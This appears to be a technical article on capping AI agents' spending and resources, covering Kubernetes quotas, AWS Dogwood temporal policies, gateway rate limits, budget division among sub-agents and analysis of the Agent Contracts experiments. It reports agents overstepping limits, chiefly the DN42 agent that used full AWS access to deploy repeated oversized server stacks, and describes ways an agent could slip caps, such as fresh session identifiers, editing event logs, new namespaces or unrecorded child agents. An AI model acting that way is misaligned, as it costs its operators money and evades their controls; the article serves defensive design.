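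A Kubernetes cluster stores a record of every object in it, so the API server can refuse a new one when a team has too many. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, often one per team. A ResourceQuota object caps what a namespace may hold in total, and a LimitRange object sets defaults and maximums for each container. This pair covers a team that runs research agents:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
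kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: agent-quota
  namespace: research-agents
spec:
  hard:
    requests.cpu: '20'
    requests.memory: 40Gi
    count/sandboxes.agents.x-k8s.io: '15'
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: LimitRange
metadata:
  name: agent-defaults
  namespace: research-agents
spec:
  limits:
    - type: Container
      defaultRequest: {cpu: '1', memory: 2Gi}
      default: {cpu: '2', memory: 4Gi}
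      max: {cpu: '4', memory: 8Gi}
```

In Kubernetes, a container's "request" is the amount of processor or memory the cluster reserves for it, and its "limit" is the most it may use. If a sandbox's author specifies neither, the LimitRange sets a default request of one processor and 2 GiB of memory. Without that default, the API server would reject the pod, because every pod in a namespace with a processor quota must specify how much it needs.

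Fifteen default sandboxes reserve 15 processors and 30 GiB, so the team reaches the cap on sandboxes first. The API server immediately rejects the sixteenth with an error that names the quota.

Larger agents can use up the processor quota before they reach the limit on sandboxes. If each data-analysis agent requests the maximum of four processors and 8 GiB, five of them use all 20 processors. The API server accepts a sixth Sandbox object, because the namespace may hold 15, but it refuses the pod that the controller then tries to create. The engineer's command therefore succeeds, but her agent doesn't start. The controller keeps trying, and the pod starts once another sandbox ends. The wait shortens the agent's running time because `shutdownTime` is a fixed date. A sandbox with an eight-hour limit that waits three hours for a processor has five hours left to work.

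Expired sandboxes can also use up the quota, because the default `Retain` policy keeps their objects and Kubernetes still counts them. Fifteen expired sandboxes would prevent the team from creating another, even if no agent were running. Setting `shutdownPolicy` to `Delete` avoids this. Environments waiting in a warm pool also count, so a pool of five leaves room for ten more.

The processor quota limits how many processors a team can reserve at once, but not the total over time. Twenty processors running for a 30-day month come to 14,400 processor-hours, and an agent that replaces each finished sandbox with a new one can use them all without exceeding the quota. All agents in a namespace also share the quota, so one faulty agent can take all 15 places and leave none for the others. An agent with permission to create namespaces can make a new one with no quota.

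Within a namespace, though, the count is reliable even when requests arrive together. The API server adds a new object to the total before storing it, and only if the total hasn't changed since the server read it. Two programs that request the last place at the same moment can't both get it. An Open Policy Agent rule using a count loaded a minute earlier would let both through.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

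A tool call leaves no object in the cluster to count. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, uses the example of a customer-service agent that issues refunds to show what a rule enforced outside the agent can guarantee. If no refund can exceed the purchase price and each order can be refunded only once, the total refunded is capped, whatever a malicious message leads the agent to attempt (Brooker, 2026). A shop with 1,000 orders of $40 can't refund more than $40,000.

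A policy engine can check the price rule using only the current request, as long as a trusted system supplies the price. To enforce the rule of one refund per order, it also needs a record of past refunds. Cedar, the language that AgentCore's gateway uses for permissions, is stateless, so its decision depends only on the request and the data that comes with it. If Cedar permits a $40 refund once, it will permit the same refund again whenever the request and data are the same.

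Something else therefore has to keep a history. The refund service can do this by looking up each order in its own database before paying. Few approaches work better for a limit on a single tool, because the check applies no matter who makes the call. The calling code can instead keep the count and pass it to the engine, as in Microsoft's policy tutorial, but then every caller has to count correctly. Keeping the history alongside the policy engine allows one rule to cover several tools without changes to any of them. For example, a company could forbid an agent from emailing outsiders after it opens a confidential file.

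### How Dogwood adds a running total

Dogwood is an open-source policy language that AWS released in August 2026 for rules of this kind. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Dogwood adds a second type of condition, written `when temporal`, which can refer to what the agent did earlier.

The history consists of events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three for each tool: a request event when the engine authorizes a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. Each event includes the call's inputs, and a response also includes the outputs. The following rule, adapted from AWS's examples, stops an agent from transferring more than $5,000 in 24 hours:

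```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTarget___send_transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
) when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (at: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"BankTarget___send_transfer"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount: dollars
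        } && tp(at)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};
```

The innermost part finds every transfer request from the past 24 hours and reads its amount. The `sum` operator adds the amounts, and the last condition forbids the transfer if the total is over 5,000. The variable `at` holds the time of each request, so two transfers of the same amount are counted separately. The total includes the current transfer because the engine adds the request to the history before it evaluates the rule. A separate permit policy has to allow transfers, since Dogwood, like Cedar, denies by default.

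AWS's example forbids a transfer that would bring the total to $3,000 or more, so an agent that has sent two transfers of $1,000 can't send a third, even though the third would only reach the cap. To let the agent spend the full amount, the policy's author has to write `>` instead of `>=`.

Replacing `sum` with `count` limits the number of calls. AWS gives a rule that allows three transfers in five minutes and denies the fourth. The open-source language also has shorter forms, such as `count_distinct_within`, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. This form counts different values, so a rule could let an agent write to five recipients any number of times and refuse a sixth.

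Cedar still makes the final decision and remains stateless. Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in the context, the part of a Cedar request that holds extra facts. When a request arrives, Dogwood's interpreter checks the event history to see whether the condition is true and fills in the field. Cedar then evaluates an ordinary policy that tests the field, much as it would test whether the user signed in with a second factor.

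This approach requires the system to store events, and decisions can take longer as the log grows. Cedar's automated analysis also does not work on policy sets with temporal conditions. AWS offers its reference interpreter for testing only, and anyone who builds a production version has to supply trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and keep customers' histories separate. An agent that can write to the event log or delete from it can change its own running total.

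### Three transfers at the same moment

Agents often make several tool calls in parallel, which can break a rule that works when calls run one after another. InfoQ reports AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any of them has finished. One version of the rule adds up responses, meaning completed transfers, while the other adds up requests.

| Transfer | Completed so far | Decision if the rule sums responses | Requested so far, including this one | Decision if the rule sums requests |
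|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

If the policy counts responses, $6,000 leaves the account. The overshoot grows with the number of simultaneous transfers. Twenty would send $40,000, because the completed total is still zero at each check. The two versions of the policy differ only in the word `response` or `request`, and a test that waits for each transfer to finish before sending the next won't reveal the difference.

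Summing requests follows the same approach as Kubernetes, which adds an object to the quota before storing it. It errs toward overcounting, which is safer but can block legitimate work. If the bank rejects an authorized $2,000 transfer, the request event remains in the history, and the agent has $3,000 left although it has sent nothing. Subtracting error events wouldn't fix this, because AgentCore also records an error when the engine denies a request. With errors subtracted, an agent could request a $50,000 transfer, be denied, and have $50,000 more to spend.

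Other rules do need to check for responses. AWS gives the example of a cool-down, which forbids a transfer if another finished in the past minute. If that rule checked for requests, it would match the current request and forbid every transfer. Checking for responses works when transfers come one after another, but two that arrive together both pass because neither has finished. AWS's rule for a single-use approval has the same gap. It permits a transfer only if none has completed since the approval, so one approval could cover several simultaneous transfers. For the cool-down, limiting the count of requests to one per minute closes the gap. The count includes the current request, so the first transfer passes and the second doesn't.

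### A new session starts a new total

AgentCore keeps a running total for each policy session, a group of gateway requests that share an identifier. The caller chooses this identifier and sends it in a header with each request, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. If the engine has a temporal policy, a request without the header fails, but one with a new identifier succeeds and starts the count from zero.

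An agent can exceed the cap this way without bad intentions. If a developer's code generates a new identifier for each task, which is a natural way to write it, an agent that does 40 tasks a day can spend up to $200,000 a day under the $5,000 cap. AWS says a session-based limit is "not a security control against a determined caller" and recommends it for shaping the behaviour of a cooperative one.

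The limit is stronger if the agent can't choose the identifier. The backend that checks session expiry dates could also set this header, using one identifier per user per day, so that all of a user's tasks that day count toward one total. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the gateway.

Adding or updating a temporal policy also resets totals, because AgentCore ends the active sessions that depend on that policy's engine. The next request in each session fails with a conflict error, and the agent has to start again with an empty history. An agent that has spent $4,900 of its $5,000 limit gets another $5,000 if somebody edits an unrelated temporal rule on the same engine. It makes sense to change these rules when few agents are running, or to give spending caps their own engine.

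AWS also limits an engine to 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators, and no condition can refer to anything more than 24 hours old. Sessions don't extend across AWS accounts or regions. If a request passes through a component outside AgentCore, such as a company's own Kubernetes cluster, that component has to forward a token that links the agent's actions, or the policies won't apply to the rest of the chain.

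The 24-hour window rules out a monthly budget. A daily cap of $5,000 allows $150,000 over 30 days. To keep monthly spending under $5,000 with only a daily cap, the team would have to set that cap at about $166, which would block any $2,000 transfer.

A monthly budget needs a ledger, a database record of how much the agent's identity has spent since the first of the month. Before each transfer, the backend adds the amount to the record in one operation that succeeds only if the new total is within the budget. If the transfer fails, the backend subtracts the amount. If the backend crashes halfway, the amount stays reserved until a cleanup job compares the ledger with the bank's records. The policy engine can read the remaining balance as context, but the reservation has to happen in the database because the balance may change after the engine reads it. Agents that share a budget need the same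 kind of record.

### Rate limits tied to the caller

AgentCore's gateway has another kind of quota, which a new session does not reset. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes limits on requests, model tokens per minute and concurrent connections. An administrator chooses how the gateway groups traffic, such as by tool, by the caller's AWS identity or by a claim in the caller's JWT, a signed token that identifies the caller. Classmethod's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* uses the "sub" claim, which identifies the user. The caller can't alter the claim without invalidating the signature, so all of the user's sessions share one allowance.

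| | Temporal policy | Gateway rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose total it is | One policy session's | A caller's, a target's or a tool's |
| Who sets the identifier | The caller | For a user, whoever issued the token |
| What it counts | Calls, or a sum of values in the calls | Requests, model tokens, open connections |
| If the identifier is missing | The request fails | The request goes through |

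As the last row shows, the gateway by default lets a request through if the rate-limit service is down or it can't find the claim. That is reasonable for a limit that protects a busy server, since a fault in the counter shouldn't stop every agent in the company, but it is a poor choice for a limit on money. AWS advises customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

A rate limit also restricts speed more than spending. An agent that runs at a cap of 100,000 model tokens per minute for 30 days uses 4.32 billion tokens, which would cost $21,600 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The gateway doesn't add up dollar amounts inside tool calls either, so it would treat a $2 transfer and a $2,000 transfer the same way.

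Teams can declare the limits in AWS's CloudFormation templates alongside the gateway. Each gateway can have up to 50 limits, with up to 1,000 entries in each, and a request must pass every limit that applies to it. Setting a caller's rate to zero blocks its traffic through the gateway within 30 seconds, about as quickly as the permissions change that ended the runaway loop. This doesn't affect other agents that use the same role, but it also doesn't block any traffic that bypasses the gateway.

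AWS has begun to offer limits in dollars as well. On 1 December 2026 it announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which can limit what each user, group or AWS role spends on models. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that the service blocks requests before they reach a model once the limit is used up, that each response shows the remaining budget, and that AWS logs every change to a limit. The service is in gated preview, so most customers can't use it yet. It would have suited the runaway agent, whose costs came from model calls.

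### The DN42 bill

Some agents spend most of their money elsewhere. The best-known case happened on DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet routing technology over private links. The network engineer Lan Tian published the earliest detailed account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, on 13 May 2026.

On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site that hosts DN42's registry. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user had asked it to join and index the network. It said its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories and asked an administrator to create the registry entries for it. It gave a deadline of the following week, when the AWS key its user had provided would expire.

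The members told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the issue. When it replied that it couldn't write code without its user's explicit permission, they told it to ask for it. In the network's chat channel, some wondered whether the message was a scam, and one worried that an "index" meant scanning every machine on the network. The agent later submitted a pull request. Lan Tian also recounts that once members understood what the agent was doing, they tried to mislead it, waste its outgoing AWS traffic and trap it in pages designed to occupy language models.

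By then the agent had built its scanner. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, it had full access to its operator's AWS account and decided it needed load balancers, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit network connection. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failure. Most DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented servers, and people who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

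The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time. After about a day, the operator saw the charges on a bank card and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30. The operator asked the DN42 mailing list for donations, and later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

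Some of this account rests on limited evidence. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that the original issue requires a sign-in and that the mailing-list message is missing from the public archive. The bill, the discount and the explanation that repeated deployments caused the cost all come from the operator, as relayed by Lan Tian.

The explanation is plausible. At a list price of a little over $2 an hour, five such servers cost about $260 a day, so one copy of the template would have been wasteful but affordable. The agent would have needed to run about 25 copies for a full day to spend $6,531 on servers alone, or fewer if load balancers and network traffic made up much of the bill.

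The duplication is odd because CloudFormation is meant to prevent it. A stack is the set of resources that CloudFormation manages together, and applying an unchanged template to an existing stack does nothing. CloudFormation also refuses to create a second stack under a name already in use in the same account and region, so the agent presumably chose a new name each time. Infrastructure-as-code prevents accidental copies only if whoever runs it keeps referring to the same stack.

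### Which limit would have stopped it

A limit on model tokens would have made almost no difference. An agent needs only a short tool call to deploy a template it has already written, so each new copy might cost a few cents in tokens and hundreds of dollars a day in servers. The servers keep running even when the agent makes no model calls. A token limit low enough to prevent the second deployment would probably have prevented the agent from writing the template.

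The simplest effective limit is stateless. AWS organisations can attach a service control policy to an account, which restricts what anyone in that account may do, whatever other permissions they have. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends one that denies expensive server types. That policy would have blocked the agent's first request for a 48-processor machine. The agent might then have looped with small servers, but 125 of those at two cents an hour each would cost about $60 a day.

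Another stateless rule could have blocked the copies. If the agent's role may create only a stack called `dn42-scanner`, an attempt to create a second stack under another name fails, with no need to count stacks. The role must also have no other way to create servers, because an agent with full access could skip CloudFormation and start them directly.

A Dogwood rule that allowed one deployment per day would have denied the second, but only if the agent had deployed through a gateway. This agent had an AWS key and could call AWS directly, so no gateway policy, including a per-user rate limit, would have applied. If the agent had been working in a cluster, a total cap on processors, like the Kubernetes quota of 20, would have blocked even one of the servers.

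The agent already had one limit, the expiry date on its key. A week at the same rate would have cost nearly $46,000, and the servers would have kept running after the key expired.

### Why billing alerts come too late

The DN42 agent's operator learned of the problem from the bank card. AWS budgets can send alerts or trigger automatic actions such as removing permissions, but both depend on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. At its average rate of $272 an hour, the agent could run up its entire bill during a 24-hour delay.

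CloudTrail, AWS's log of calls to its services, records a new server or stack within minutes. At that average rate, an alert ten minutes after an unexpected deployment would have arrived after about $45 of spending. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts for new servers, new stacks and model calls before giving an agent its first credentials. It also recommends running each agent workload in its own account, so that strict rules there don't affect anyone else.

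The delay matters even more when the money is spent on models, because nobody has to build anything first. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, running up a charge of $14,000 in a single day. The agency's chatbot was supposed to use only Haiku, a cheap model, at an expected cost of under $100, but the keys gave access to every model on the service. A cap on tokens or dollars would have helped a great deal if it had applied to the keys. A limit in the chatbot's code would not have affected the attackers, because they never used the chatbot.

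Unlike billing data, logged events don't include prices. A log entry shows that somebody started five m8g.12xlarge servers, but the team has to know already that this is expensive. Traffic charges are even harder to predict from the event that creates a server. Billing alerts remain useful for traffic charges, and for costs that build up slowly, such as a forgotten disk, where a day's delay adds little to the bill.

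Somebody or something also has to act on an early alert. Even with an alert after ten minutes, the bill would have grown by about $2,200 if the DN42 operator had been asleep for eight hours. An automatic response can block the agent's role from making further deployments as soon as the second stack appears. That stops the copying, but the servers in the first two stacks keep running until a cleanup program deletes them.

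## How is a budget divided when agents create other agents, and what does it cost in results?

An agent with a $50 limit and nine helpers can spend $500 in total if each helper also starts with $50. Any per-agent quota has this weakness, and agents routinely create helpers. A research agent may give the searching to one helper, the analysis to another and the writing to a third. Whoever sets the limit needs a rule for dividing it when the agent divides the work.

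*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) contains the fullest proposal. It starts from the Contract Net Protocol, a 1980 scheme for assigning tasks among a group of programs, and uses contracts to limit how much an agent may consume while doing a task.

### What an agent contract contains

A contract has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

| Part | What it fixes | Example for a code-review agent |
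|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | A repository name and the number of a pull request |
| O | Output format and minimum quality | A summary, a list of issues and a verdict, with 80% of issues correctly identified |
| S | Skills the agent may use | Reading code and running tests, but not making payments |
| R | Resources | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 |
| T | Time | 30 minutes from activation |
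| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | All files reviewed (0.7), every issue given a severity (0.3) |
| Ψ | Termination conditions | A resource used up, time run out, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the example agent could succeed without grading the issues by severity.

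An active contract ends in one of four states. It is *fulfilled* if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, *violated* if a resource runs out first, *expired* if time runs out first, and *terminated* if somebody cancels it. An agent limited to fifty outside calls has to stop after the fiftieth, even if it has 60,000 tokens left.

The definitions leave two gaps. An unrecoverable error is a termination condition, but none of the four end states covers it. The formulas also conflict at the limit, so an agent that has used exactly 100,000 tokens is within its budget under one and in violation under another. AWS's transfer cap raised the same choice between `>` and `>=`.

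### Dividing 100,000 tokens

Ye and Tan's central rule, conservation, is that the child agents' budgets for each resource may not add up to more than the parent's.

Suppose an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, has 100,000 tokens and three child agents. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises. Holding back 10% leaves 90,000 tokens, so an equal split gives each child 30,000. If the orchestrator expects one task to be twice as hard as each of the others, it can give that task 45,000 tokens and the others 22,500 each. It can also let the children request their own budgets, up to a cap.

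With the equal split, the first child finishes after using 18,000 tokens. Its unused tokens join the reserve in a shared pool:

B_available = B_reserve + Σ(b_j − c_j) = 10,000 + (30,000 − 18,000) = 22,000

Here b_j is the budget of a child that has finished and c_j is what it consumed. The orchestrator can use the pool to help a child that is running short.

The formula doesn't subtract tokens already granted from the pool. If the orchestrator gives all 22,000 tokens to the second child and then recalculates, the result is still 22,000, so the orchestrator could promise the same tokens to the third child. The children could then use 18,000, 52,000 and 52,000 tokens, or 122,000 in total. An implementation has to deduct each grant from the pool immediately.

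Conservation also limits how far agents can multiply. If every agent keeps 10% of its budget and splits the rest among three children, each child gets 30% of its parent's budget. Starting from 100,000 tokens, the children have 30,000 each, the grandchildren 9,000 and the next generation 2,700. The generation after that has 81 agents with 810 tokens each, which may not be enough to read their instructions. This works without a separate limit on the number of agents, although a large starting budget can still support many small ones.

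*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts the orchestrator's own tokens: a parent's consumption plus its children's budgets must fit within the parent's budget. In the example, the orchestrator has to plan the work, read three reports and write the answer with the 10,000 tokens it kept, so three reports of 4,000 tokens each would be too long. The paper's software checks the whole planned tree of agents before the first model call, so it can reject an impossible plan before any agent runs. This doesn't help if the orchestrator decides how many children it needs as it goes along. The paper also criticises Agent Contracts for enforcing conservation only after agents have consumed resources. This criticism is half right, because Ye and Tan's software checks consumption afterwards but checks the division when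 the orchestrator hands out budgets.

Time needs a different rule because three children that run in parallel for an hour use only one hour of the orchestrator's time. Adding up their durations would be needlessly strict. The rule only needs to require that no child's deadline is later than its parent's, since children could otherwise keep spending after the agent that needed their results has stopped.

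### Spending the same tokens twice

Conservation works only if spending is recorded correctly. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects, plus 47 related reports, such as requests for missing budget features. Eleven of the 110 entries involve delegation to several agents, though two raters often disagreed about how to sort the entries by cause.

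Khan reproduced one such fault. Several agents shared a counter, and each checked the balance before the others had deducted their spending, much like the three $2,000 transfers that got past a $5,000 cap. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 trials without a lock on the counter, and never with one. Khan also wrote a Rust library in which splitting a budget uses up the original, so a program that tries to spend a budget it has already delegated won't compile. The lock works as well as the library if every developer remembers to use it. Most of the incidents came from Python projects, which can't use the compiler check.

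Even a correct lock doesn't prevent overspending when a child is slow. Suppose an orchestrator gets no reply from a child for ten minutes, takes back its 30,000 tokens and gives them to a replacement. The first child then finishes, having used 25,000. If the replacement uses its full budget, the two have consumed 55,000 tokens from an allowance of 30,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies this double spend, and its ledger has separate categories for budget that is in transit, reserved or quarantined. A simpler precaution is to treat a silent child's budget as spent until something outside the child confirms that it has stopped. In the AgentCore runaway case, the service had marked the session as terminated while the container was still calling the model, so reclaiming its budget then would have been a mistake.

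Two agents can use the same helper's result, so delegation doesn't always form a tree. Charging both agents for the helper's tokens counts them twice, and charging neither leaves them out of the total, so each token needs to be charged to exactly one budget.

If an agent uses a shell command to start another agent outside the framework and gives it a copied model key, the orchestrator does not record the child's usage or deduct it from the budget. To prevent this, the platform can keep model keys out of the agents' reach, issue each approved child a credential tied to its share of the budget, and refuse model calls made without one.

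### One call can exceed the budget

Providers report how many tokens a model call used only after the call returns. A child that has used 29,000 of its 30,000 tokens could make one more call, use 9,000 and finish at 38,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system can't stop that call, only refuse the next one. If all three children did the same, they would exceed their budgets by a combined 24,000 tokens, more than twice the reserve.

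The gap is smaller if the software limits the length of each answer, which most providers allow. Khan's library goes further and reserves the highest likely cost before each call. It refuses the call if the reservation exceeds the remaining budget, and otherwise refunds the unused part afterwards. Khan compared the library with five existing tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. All five tools exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while the library never did. Because a step can cost almost any amount, tools that limit the number of steps did especially badly in a related test, where spending reached 1,395% of the cap.

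In a separate comparison at the same two-cent cap, Khan found that Agent Contracts also stayed within budget. This is outside evidence that its enforcement works, but a test at one small cap doesn't rule out the overshoot that Ye and Tan themselves describe.

Reserving tokens in advance can block calls that would have fit within the budget. Khan's default estimate sets aside four to six times what a call actually uses. If a 2,000-token call needs a 10,000-token reservation, an agent with 9,000 tokens left can't make it. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand brings the reservation close to actual use but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Reservations also fail for models with hidden reasoning, because providers bill for reasoning tokens that the limit on answer length doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control.

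### Telling the agent its budget

All of these limits work from outside the agent. A team can also state the budget in the agent's prompt and update it as the work proceeds, which Ye and Tan call soft enforcement. This lets the agent plan its work and write up what it has found before it reaches the limit. Otherwise, it may be cut off in the middle of a task and use its tokens without producing a result.

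But the agent may ignore its stated budget. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets. Greater general ability doesn't reliably fix this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five frontier agents could predict, at each step, a range for their remaining budget and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Across four environments, the correlation between an agent's strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35. It also found that training can improve this awareness, which would let an orchestrator stop a child early when it is unlikely to finish, or give it more from the pool.

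An agent's stated budget may also leave out tokens that the model provider charges for. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt under which the agent's reasoning and code count toward its budget, but the task description and the environment's replies do not. Providers normally charge for that input too. An agent that rereads a 50,000-token file at every step could stay within its stated budget and still be expensive.

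A prompt therefore helps an agent spend its budget well, but an external limit is needed to stop it from overspending. Ye and Tan used both together, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### What the coding experiment shows

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote Python code and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without:

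| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Budget stated in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls per problem | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The headline result is a 90% reduction in tokens, but the paper's own figures rule out the token budget as the cause. The variance of token use with a contract was 10.1 million, a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. In any set of 70 numbers, none can be more than about 8.3 standard deviations above the average, so no run with a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, and the 50,000-token cap never stopped one.

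The savings must have come from the other differences between the two conditions. A lower limit on rounds would explain much of the drop in model calls, from 9.0 to 4.5, but average tokens per call also fell, from about 3,800 to about 770. The agents may have written less because the prompt told them their budget, or they may have had less earlier conversation to reread. Changing only one setting at a time could separate these effects.

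The average also overstates what a typical run saved. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few enormous runs must account for much of the total. Preventing such runs is a good reason to set limits, but a team whose agents rarely have them shouldn't expect to cut its bill by 90%.

The agents solved five fewer problems with a contract than without one. Ye and Tan report that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show that the two conditions were equally successful. The p-value is roughly compatible with anything from 16 percentage points fewer successes with a contract to two points more.

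Whether the savings justify solving five fewer problems depends on the value of a solution. Without contracts, the agents used about 2.2 million more tokens, or about 436,000 for each extra problem solved, which comes to $2.18 at the price of $5 per million tokens assumed earlier. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer to solve the problem should probably accept the higher bill and use a limit only to stop the few runs that have gone badly wrong.

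### Research, puzzles and crisis messages

The second experiment tested the conservation rule. On 50 topics, an orchestrator divided up to 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Ye and Tan report no violations of conservation, meaning that the budgets the orchestrator assigned never added up to more than the total. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The excess of 16,000 was larger than the 10–15% reserve that Ye and Tan recommend, so another agent's unused tokens might have had to cover it.

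Language models graded the reports. The standard deviation of the grades was 1.75 with contracts and 9.07 without, but a single failed run without a contract caused most of the difference. If that run is excluded, the variance without contracts is only 1.4 times the variance with them. Ye and Tan don't claim that contracts improved average quality.

For the third experiment, they gave the model 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract:

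| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

Balanced mode used 75% more tokens than urgent mode and solved 16 percentage points more puzzles, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Ye and Tan see a trade-off between resources and quality, but the timeouts suggest that the time limit mattered more than the extra reasoning. If every timeout counted as a failure, as seems likely, urgent mode solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished and balanced mode solved 43 of 45, or about 95% in each case. Urgent mode might have done nearly as well with a longer time limit and no extra reasoning. A team whose agents fail under strict contracts should check which limit is responsible before raising all of them.

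In the last experiment, single agents wrote messages for 24 crises. Agents with a contract that set a quality threshold and limited revisions used 23% fewer tokens than agents without one, and the difference in quality wasn't significant. The limit improved the result in only one of the 24 cases, where the agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything, while its counterpart finished.

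Ye and Tan's experiments used short tasks, often only a few thousand tokens long, so they don't show how a tight budget affects an agent that works for hours on a large program. Such an agent may need to explore several dead ends before it finds the answer, and a tight budget could reduce its performance by far more than the seven percentage points lost on the coding problems.

### The $47,000 loop

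Ye and Tan open their paper with a story that many articles about agent costs repeat. In late 2025, a company had four agents doing market research. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, until the team received a $47,000 bill.

The paper cites a November 2025 Tech Startups article by Teja Kusireddy. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* says the story first appeared on Medium, and that Tech Startups picked it up and added details about the agents' roles. The article is therefore not independent confirmation. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* attributes the story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent this kind of failure, and warns readers about its promotional tone.

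The reported weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 also don't add up to the $47,000 total. They come to $25,658, and nobody explains the other $21,342. The versions also differ on what the team knew. In most of them the loop ran undetected, but TinyFish writes that the team reportedly had monitoring and could see the loop but had no way to stop it from software.

The story could be true. A bill of $47,000 over 11 days is about $178 an hour, a little over twice the rate of the AgentCore loop, which is documented in a detailed bug report. Other reported losses are larger or faster. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at an unnamed financial company that hit a corrupted value and spent about $50,000 in under an hour. Churchill attributes the case to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. *Amazon's AI agents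 racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon overspent by $1.8 million on an AI coding project and didn't notice for nearly five months. The largest single loss in Khan's catalogue is only about $2,150, but companies with much larger losses may not describe them in a public issue tracker.

The $47,000 figure therefore comes from one account by a company with something to sell, and it is better used as an illustration than as evidence of what runaway agents usually cost.

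The example also illustrates why a budget has to cover the whole conversation. Neither agent had created the other. If each request for clarification had counted as a new task with a new budget, every contract in the loop could have ended as fulfilled while the bill kept growing. Anhaia recommends a dollar limit on the whole conversation. At $178 an hour, a $50 limit would have ended this one in about 17 minutes.

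## Who approves the creation of an agent, and who must renew it?

Somebody has to choose a number for every limit described so far, from a shutdown time to a shared budget, and attach it to a particular agent. This is easiest before the agent exists, because the company can refuse to create an agent without limits. Engineers can declare the agent in a file that software and colleagues check, or an identity system such as Microsoft's Entra can issue the agent an account on set conditions, and many companies will need both.

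### One request, from file to registry

Suppose an engineer wants to create the invoice agent. Her platform team has written a Terraform module, a reusable block of infrastructure code, that turns a short declaration into an account, a sandbox template and a quota. The team chose the field names itself:

```hcl
module "invoice_agent" {
  source  = "app.terraform.io/example-corp/agent/azure"
  version = "2.1.0"

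  name               = "invoice-reconciler"
  purpose            = "Match supplier invoices to payments every night"
  owner              = "engineer@example.com"
  sponsor            = "accounts.lead@example.com"
  permissions        = ["invoices:read", "payments:read", "reports:write"]
  expires_on         = "2027-06-30"
  monthly_budget_usd = 200
  max_child_agents   = 0
}
```

The person requesting the agent opens a pull request with the file that defines it. HCP Terraform draws up a plan and checks it against the company's rules. If the plan passes every rule, the team's automation merges the file and Terraform builds the agent without human review. If a rule calls for human review, the request waits for someone to decide.

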